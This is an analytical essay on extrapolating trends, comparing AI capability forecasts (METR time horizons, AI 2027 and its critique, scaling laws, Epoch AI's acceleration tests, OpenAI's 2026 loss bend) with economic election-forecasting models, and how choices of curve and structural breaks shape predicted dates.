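Titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time-horizon data. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR's chart had only 11 data points at the time, and Titotal concluded that six or more parameters were far too many. Titotal agreed with METR's decision to fit a plain exponential.

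The forecasters' preferred version also used scores on RE-Bench, for which they had drawn an S-curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, a third above their estimate of the best human score. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve was already close to it. Titotal did not believe this result either, because the ceiling of a logistic curve can't be estimated until the data are clearly past the inflection point. The critique ends with six curves that all arguably fit the record but give predictions for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

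In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and admitted several mistakes. Fixing one bug, which made AI speed up research too much too early, made the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median arrival date in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

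They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence and relied on two other arguments. First, a time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with finite computing and research, the curve must become vertical at some point. Second, very long tasks depend mainly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long project to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

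The first argument is about where the curve ends, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. The forecasters consider this conceivable but less likely. They also accept that even a superintelligent AI might have a finite horizon if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. The second argument is more useful for forecasting the next few years, but titotal doubted it because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

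The forecasters had a good answer to the nanosecond test. They treat the doubling time as dependent on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This makes the model coherent, but how much the doublings shorten remains a judgment. Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of doublings at different horizons from his own coding experience, without first checking what his estimates implied for the curve. His estimates suggested that the curve accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

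### The later model and its extra parameters

In December 2025 the group released the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Most of the change came from how the group modeled AI's contribution to research, and less from new data. In the model, the trend can bend down as growth in computing and staff slows, or up as AI speeds up research or longer tasks become easier to master. The group says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

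METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the model. Changing only the parameter that controls how quickly doublings get easier or harder could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It relates the share of AI research that AI can automate to computing power and software efficiency. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The alternative is easier to understand, but its inputs are also educated guesses. Kwa doubts that anyone could test it on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

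The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's newer data showed faster doubling. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named disagreement about the curve's shape as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons. It added two measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers).

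The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, the same calculation would give spring 2030. This forecast still assumes the shape of the curve, but much of the disagreement is now about current uplift, which experiments can measure.

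### Causal accounts and stated priors

If several curves fit equally well, a good reason to prefer one of them is a causal explanation of what drives growth and why that should produce the curve's shape. The explanation should also predict something besides the points used to fit the curve. The two-part S-curve did this by predicting that gains from reasoning would begin to run out in mid-2026. The claim that planning skills carry over between long tasks can also be tested by checking whether doublings get easier once tasks take weeks or months.

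Forecasters can also measure the cause of an upward bend directly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate is imprecise, since METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. It is still better evidence of a feedback loop than a slight bend in a chart, because it concerns the mechanism that is supposed to cause the bend. All of the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

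Without a convincing causal account, a forecaster can state a prior weight for each shape and let readers change it. In the LessWrong reanalysis, equal weights on the linear and quadratic trends give an average date of spring 2031 for a 125-year horizon, and putting 80% on the linear trend moves that average to the beginning of 2032. The forecast should also keep each trend's range of dates, since the average may fall between two outcomes that are each more likely.

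Choosing the exponential for its simplicity also relies on a prior. That prior is sensible for short forecasts, since a simpler curve is less prone to overfitting. But simplicity is a weaker reason to expect the same growth rate five years from now, when the supply of chips, money and researchers may be growing at a different pace.

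## Forecasts from training compute and scaling laws

Unlike a curve drawn through capability scores, compute-based forecasts include a cause of progress. They predict how much computation developers will use for training, then estimate how capable the resulting models will be. This involves three separate estimates based on very different data.

A forecaster first has to predict how fast training compute will grow, based on past growth and what is known about chips and budgets. Sarma and colleagues put past growth at four- to sixfold a year. They count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because the trends follow from hardware economics and from investors risking their own money. But five more years of growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the fourfold rate and by about 7,800 at the sixfold rate.

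The forecaster then needs to know how compute lowers a model's prediction error. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2 means a typical probability of about 14%. Researchers have measured how loss falls in hundreds of controlled training runs, and a formula fitted to such runs is called a scaling law.

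Finally, the forecaster has to convert loss into ability on tasks. The data for this step are benchmark scores, which are much less regular. Forecasting time horizons directly from compute is hardly possible, since only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had figures for both.

### The formula and its five fitted numbers

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

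*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>a</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>b</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers choose *N* and *D* for each run and estimate the five constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b*.

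*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected values of *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. With these values, a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.530, which is *E* plus 0.357 from model size and 0.356 from data.

Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less data. The model size that minimizes the loss for a given compute *C* grows as *C*<sup>b/(a+b)</sup>, which is close to the square root of compute with these values. The part of the loss above *E*, called the reducible loss, then falls as *C*<sup>−ab/(a+b)</sup>, or about *C*<sup>−0.18</sup>, so ten times as much compute removes about a third of it.

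Scaling-law researchers have more data than election forecasters and more control over how it is produced. Abramowitz fitted four numbers to fifteen elections, leaving 11 degrees of freedom, while Besiroglu and colleagues' main fit estimated five numbers from 240 runs, leaving 235. Researchers also set *N* and *D* and keep the training text and model design the same, whereas growth, approval and the candidates all change at once between elections. They can also repeat a run if its result looks odd.

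However, the runs in a study share a training recipe, so a flaw in the recipe can affect all of them. More runs with the same recipe would not reveal the flaw.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws gave different advice

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws in 2020. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), they found that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup>, where *C* is training compute. By that rule, a developer with 100 times more compute should build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so the same developer should increase each tenfold.

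Both teams used controlled runs, so scarcity of data doesn't explain the difference. Reviewing later work in *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) list several causes of discrepancies between scaling laws. Researchers have counted operations and parameters differently, used different warm-ups (gradual increases in the learning rate at the start of training), and tuned the settings at each scale with varying care.

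Several of these choices matter most for small models. A fixed-length warm-up takes up a larger share of a short run, and a part of the model that researchers leave out of the count is a larger share of a small model. Errors concentrated in small runs tilt the fitted line, whereas an equal error in all runs would only shift it. The tilt matters more the further a forecaster extends the line.

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 finding that total loss falls roughly as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is training compute, has held up better. Nearly all later studies that fit a formula without the irreducible loss term *E* report about the same exponent.

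### An interval that would have needed 600,000 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways. One was to fit the five-parameter formula, which gave an exponent of 0.454 for the growth of model size, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI thought this interval implausibly narrow. They reconstructed the data for about 240 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the formula again.

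Their exponent was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

One of the original study's lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look so small that the fitting software stopped too early. The team had calculated the interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs. Those fits also stopped early, close to where they started, so they barely differed from one another.

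The mistake affected the estimates as well as the interval. The original formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with the team's other two methods and with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained following its own recommendation. It still supports the main finding that model size and data should grow together. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise reading of the chart and found an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide.

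The two versions of the formula also show how a small error in the fit grows beyond the range of the data. For the billion-parameter model above, their predicted losses agree to within 0.001. For Chinchilla, which took far more compute than the runs in the fit, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92 and the corrected one gives 1.97. By the corrected formula, reaching 1.92 would take about ten times the compute Chinchilla used.

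### Predicting GPT-4's loss

Some forecasts from scaling laws have nevertheless been very accurate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve with three estimated parameters, *L* = *aC*<sup>b</sup> + *c*, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

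This was an out-of-sample test, and the extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude. But it was one outcome, at a company that controlled the training method and had built its systems to behave predictably. Companies also have more reason to publish a success like this than a failure.

Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open project Delphi, reports a more recent test, a publicly preregistered forecast of the final loss of the project's largest run. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Most of the loss is irreducible, so the error is larger than it sounds, but it is still small. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 0.2% difference in loss at that scale is equivalent to about 10% more or less compute.

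Despite these successes, the same data can support different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four real sets of 81 to 149 runs, including Delphi's smaller runs, and looked for other versions of the five-number formula that fitted at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years.

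These fits were chosen because they were the most extreme, and a typical pair would disagree less. Part of the gap also arose because the software had not found the best fit. Better optimization can reduce that problem, but it can't always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example with ten data points, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed that example to be ambiguous, but a forecaster with ten real data points would have no easy way to know whether their data were also ambiguous.

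The formula may also have the wrong shape in places the runs don't cover. For a fixed amount of text, it predicts that the loss keeps falling forever as the model grows, but in practice a model much too large for its data can overfit and get worse. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs, all with very little text for the size of the model, out of their main fit because the formula described them badly.

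### From prediction error to benchmark scores

A forecaster who predicts the loss correctly still has to work out what a model with that loss can do. Performance on benchmark tasks, which researchers call "downstream" of pretraining, is harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as the loss fell. On the others, they got worse, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low before jumping.

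The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which found that the average over many tasks was predictable and left individual tasks to future work. The two findings are compatible because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average. Lourie and colleagues also used a strict criterion to arrive at the 39%. A task counted as predictable only if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a sudden jump failed even if some other curve could describe it.

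Small changes in the experimental setup can change the scaling trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared ten tasks and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

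Benchmark scores are less regular than loss partly because of how they are calculated. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets credit only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, so a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers. In the Delphi project, scores stay near chance in models trained with less than about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, so a forecaster who had only the scores of those models would see no trend to extend.

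OpenAI predicted the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On a different task, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

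Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. In 130 experiments at Apple, they skipped the loss and related accuracy *Q* directly to compute:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*<sup>α</sup>

A curve with only two fitted numbers per benchmark, *A* and α, predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. A more flexible curve with six fitted numbers had an average error of 2.5 points.

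In a comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, the formula that predicts accuracy directly had an average relative error of about 2%. Methods that first predicted an intermediate measure of prediction error and then converted it to accuracy had errors of 6% to 7%, a difference the researchers attribute to compounding errors. The result is good evidence for short extrapolations with a fixed training method. But at the historical rate, compute would grow 6.7-fold in about 14 months, and most compute-based forecasts extend much further.

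Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave some error in converting it to task performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual S-shaped conversion formula on 66 tasks, using the true loss. The formula's predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times larger for new families of models than for repeat runs of familiar ones, which is worrying for forecasts about models that nobody has built yet.

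A small neural network that also uses a model's scores from the first fifth of its training reduced the average error to 1.99 points. The network has 19.5 million parameters, but it was trained on 9,504 accuracy curves and tested on runs outside its training data. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes.

Researchers disagree about whether two models with the same loss have the same abilities. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained using different methods to stretch limited data, all fell on a single curve relating loss to average scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical loss differed substantially in ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, which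 could reconcile such results. Developers often change their data between model generations, so a conversion from loss to ability fitted to old models may not work for new ones.

Capabilities also depend on what developers do after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best scores one could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. But on difficult mathematics, new models kept beating the curve, so a forecast based on it would have predicted too little progress.

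### How the errors combine in a forecast date

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will pass some test when the reducible loss is half its current level. If the loss falls as *C*<sup>−0.18</sup>, this takes 2<sup>1/0.18</sup>, or about 47, times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, the wait is 2.4 years. In general, the number of years is

*T* = ln *k*/(*s* ln *g*),

where *k* is the factor by which the reducible loss must fall, *s* is the scaling exponent (0.18 here) and *g* is the yearly growth factor of compute.

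The forecaster is moderately unsure of all three. Compute might grow threefold or sevenfold a year, the exponent might be 0.15 or 0.21, and the test might require the loss to fall by a factor of 1.6 or 2.5. These ranges are invented, but none is unreasonably wide given the evidence above.

| What varies | Range | Years until AI passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute per year | 7-fold to 3-fold | 2.0 to 3.5 |
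| Scaling exponent | 0.21 to 0.15 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Required fall in reducible loss | 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| All three, if the errors are independent | | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| All three at their extremes | | 1.2 to 5.6 |

Each source of error alone gives a range of at most about 1.6 years. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range is 2.4 years, equal to the central forecast. The calculation treats each range as an interval with the same probability, say 90%, and adds the squares of the errors in the logarithm of *T*.

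But the errors may not be independent. If more compute brings smaller improvements than expected, investors may also pay for less of it, so a low exponent and slow growth would tend to occur together. This would move the late end of the range towards 5.6 years.

Uncertainty about the required loss has the largest effect, though little of it shows in the dates. A 1.6-fold fall takes about 14 times today's compute and a 2.5-fold fall about 160 times, but exponential growth in compute covers that difference in a year and a half. If compute grew more slowly, the same uncertainty would delay the late date much more than the early one.

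Published intervals can leave out one of the links. Ho and colleagues extended their combined capability score by three years, to October 2028, and converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They didn't use compute, but they did have to convert one measure into another, with the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

With this formula, an error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. The interval for capability growth, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, produces an 11-fold spread in the horizon after three years. The published interval for the horizon also spans a factor of about 11, so it seems to reflect only uncertainty about growth, with the conversion from capability to horizon taken as exact.

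## When the process behind the trend changes

A forecaster who extends a fitted relation assumes that the process behind the data will stay the same. If the process changes enough that the old relation no longer holds, statisticians call the change a regime change or a structural break.

Suppose a formula predicts the vote for the president's party as *a* + *b* × growth. In a regime change, *a* or *b* takes a new value, perhaps because voters stop holding presidents responsible for the economy. The forecast can also fail with *a* and *b* unchanged, if growth falls outside the range of past elections. Nobody has observed how voters react to growth at that level, and a relation that looked linear within the old range may not be linear beyond it. Either problem can produce a large error, and you can't tell from one error which problem caused it.

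Most AI trends use the date as their input, so every forecast lies outside the observed range. A regime change is a further risk and can appear as a jump, a new slope or both.

### Election formulas in the pandemic

The 2020 US presidential election combined an extreme input with a possible change in the process behind the trend. Oxford Economics, a consulting firm, used unemployment, disposable income and inflation to forecast the popular vote. Its model matched the winner in 16 of the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016, though many of those elections took place before the firm built it. In February 2020, the model predicted that Donald Trump would get 55% of the vote (Colvin, 2020, *Here's how much Trump's campaign has been hurt by the pandemic*). By May, it predicted 35% (KVIA, *Trump will lose in a landslide because of the economy*). Trump received 47.7% of the two-party vote, so the first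 forecast was 7.3 points too high and the second 12.7 points too low.

The May forecast assumed that unemployment would still be above 13% in the autumn, with real income per person down nearly 6% and prices falling. Unemployment had dropped to about 7% by October, so part of the error came from its economic assumptions. The rest could have arisen because the formula didn't hold for so deep a slump, or because voters judged a pandemic recession differently from an ordinary one.

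James Campbell treated these two possibilities separately in a September 2020 forecast for the Center for Politics. The economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 31.7% in the second quarter. In election years from 1948 to 2016, median second-quarter growth was 3.3%, and the economy shrank in that quarter only in 1980. With a coefficient like the 0.72 in Abramowitz's formula, the 35-point drop from the median would lower a president's vote share by 25 points. Campbell capped the economic decline at 3%, reasoning that a bad economy can do only limited political damage, and forecast about 44% of the vote for Trump.

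Campbell rejected this figure too, because he doubted that voters blamed Trump for a shutdown both parties had supported. Approval ratings backed this up, since half the public approved of Trump's handling of the economy. He therefore treated the economy as neutral and forecast 49.1%. The result fell between his two figures. It was sensible to use approval ratings, because they gave him evidence before the election that the usual relation between the economy and the vote had changed. But he fits his formula without 2008, the year of the financial crisis, so its standard error reflects only normal years.

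In August 2020, Tien and Lewis-Beck forecast Trump's vote share with a formula that had two inputs, presidential approval and economic growth over the first half of the year. That growth had ranged from −1.4% to 4.2% in earlier election years and was now −5.4%. They capped it at −4.14%, three times the previous low, and forecast 43.3%, which was 4.4 points too low. Capping it at the previous low would have given about 46.5%. They could not use past elections to choose between these caps.

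For their 2024 forecast, Tien and Lewis-Beck tested whether the pandemic had changed the effect of growth by adding a term that applied only to 2020. With this term the model fits 2020 exactly, so the other coefficients depend only on the 18 earlier elections. Each point of growth is then worth 1.17 points of the vote, compared with 0.78 when 2020 is treated like any other year, so a single election with an extreme input had reduced the coefficient by a third. Letting approval have a different effect in 2020 gave an identical fit, because that version also matches 2020 exactly. Since neither term was statistically significant, they concluded that the pandemic's effects were minimal, but one election is too little data to tell whether either relationship changed.

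### Partisanship and the economic vote

Some political scientists think a slower change in how the economy affects votes had already begun. If most people vote for their party whatever happens, economic growth can sway fewer voters. Ellis and Ura (2021), in *Polarization and the Decline of Economic Voting in American National Elections*, argued that economic information should matter less as polarization increases. Their update, *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020* (2025), added the 2020 result to their formula.

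Studies of states, counties and individual voters also suggest that polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting. ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting* (2024) summarizes a study by Robert Embree, who used state results and surveys to show the effect of having fewer swing voters. *Is It Still the Economy?* (2025) finds in county results that when politics is polarized, fewer voters punish the president's party for a weak economy by switching sides or staying home. Schaffner and Soler's *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era* finds in surveys from 2020 to 2024 that partisans mostly stayed loyal unless they were suffering the worst hardship.

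National results have also become less variable. The president's party won between 44.6% and 61.8% of the two-party vote from 1948 to 1996, and between 46.3% and 52.0% from 2000 to 2024. We would expect this if few voters can be persuaded, but it doesn't show that the economy in particular matters less.

Before the 2024 election, Abramowitz told Marketplace that models using economic conditions were "just not working very well anymore", and he decided not to make a forecast for the first time in his career. In the same article, *It's getting harder to predict the economy's effect on presidential elections*, Lewis-Beck replied that forecasters can adjust their models for polarization. He said that someone always says the economy won't matter, and that it has mattered in every election this millennium.

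Tien and Lewis-Beck, in *Economics, COVID, Election Forecasting*, concluded that voters punished Trump at least as much as they had punished earlier presidents in similar circumstances. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their forecast, which underestimated him by 4.4 points, unless the formula exaggerates the effect of such a deep slump.

National results can't settle the dispute soon. A forecaster who dates the change to 2000 has only seven elections to work with, and fitting Abramowitz's four coefficients to them would leave three degrees of freedom. Polarization has also risen gradually for decades, so it is hard to separate from other gradual changes. The county and survey studies have far more observations, but all the counties in an election share one national economy and the same two candidates.

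A model's poor record may also have nothing to do with a change in voters. In 2016 the financial firm Moody's Analytics predicted that Hillary Clinton would win 326 electoral votes, but she won 232. Morris's *Don't pay attention to election forecasting models based only on economics* suggests partisanship as one explanation, but adds that models based only on the economy may never have been very good. An overfitted formula and one that stopped working because voters changed can look the same, since both fit the old elections and miss the new ones.

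### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

AI trends have the same problem, although new observations arrive faster. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test.

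| Curve | Score at time *t* | Quantities estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | 2 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a different *a* and *b* for each group | 4 |
| Line with at most one bend | *a* + *bt*, with a new slope after the bend | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | 3 |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 3 |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)<sup>p</sup> | 4 |
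| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>ct</sup> | 3 |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | 3 |

Reasoning models, trained to work step by step, began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, at least four or five of them, and measured how well the curve predicted the later ones. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. This test is much closer to real forecasting than the election forecasters' method of dropping one point from the middle of a series.

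On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not identify a precise growth rate. The conclusions held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted, for example by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

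A single straight line, with no acceleration, predicted WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

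The result is fairly strong for such short series, because a test on later data penalizes curves that fit noise. With four or five models, a curve with four estimated quantities has at most one degree of freedom left, so its early forecasts can be very poor. But the number of windows overstates the number of separate tests, because the ECI windows began in June 2024 and fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between then and the study's publication. The forecaster also has to know that reasoning models belong on their own line, and nobody could have fitted that line before the first reasoning models came out.

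In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rises by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The trend lines are fitted to ten record-setting non-reasoning models and 13 reasoning models. Refitting the non-reasoning line to the published scores without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6 to almost 11 points a year, while the reasoning slope stays at about 14 without o1-mini, the earliest model in that line. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the next non-reasoning record didn't come until February 2024. Non-reasoning models then improved quickly for a year, so much of the acceleration may have begun before reasoning models appeared.

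An earlier Epoch AI study, which estimated the date of a single change in growth rate from the data, also fits this reading. It found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The same method found a 40% rise in the growth rate of METR's time horizon in October 2024. Such dates are imprecise when only a few models come out each year, so the six-month gap between them doesn't imply two separate causes.

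The frontier can also speed up because a different company takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, which made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but its pace similarly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, each company accelerated once, and a forecaster who saw two accelerations of the whole frontier would be wrong to expect a third.

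Whether a trend jumps or changes slope matters for forecasts, because a jump raises all later values by the same amount, while a new slope adds more every year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models, leaving out different models each time. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay thinks a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. Part of what looks like a much faster trend could therefore be a one-time gain.

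### The drop in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI has since published evidence of a sharper change, in a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss, for 13 of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected lines to this data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the next nine months than in the previous four years.

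This is surprising given scaling laws. If compute grows at a steady rate, the reducible loss shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the yearly drops should get smaller. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) would have to double about seven times as often.

One explanation for the rapid fall in loss is that OpenAI was catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had already reached about the level of GPT-5.5. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and accumulated computing capacity at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman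 described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. If so, the rapid fall should end when OpenAI has used up this backlog of research and computing capacity.

AI's own contribution to research could also explain the change, which would suggest that the fast rate will continue or increase. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Pachocki's view that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. But a burst in 2027 can't explain a change in February 2026, so this explanation holds only if AI was already speeding up pretraining research by then.

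Better training data could also have helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the designs and datasets predate the 2026 change, and the runs used far less compute than OpenAI does.

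Some of the change may come from how the loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record doesn't correct for this. The new tokenizer usually produces fewer tokens, each harder to predict, which would make later models look worse than they are. The switch came in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026, but it could make the earlier slope too flat and so inflate the ratio between the slopes. If the true earlier rate was 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the loss fell about five times as fast after the break as before it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole chart's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

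Nine months of data fit both a catch-up that will soon end and a lasting acceleration. Other companies' records could help distinguish them, because a change in how AI research works should eventually affect several companies, while a backlog at OpenAI would affect only OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Differences in tokenizers and test text make the companies' loss levels hard to compare, but not the dates of any bends in their curves.

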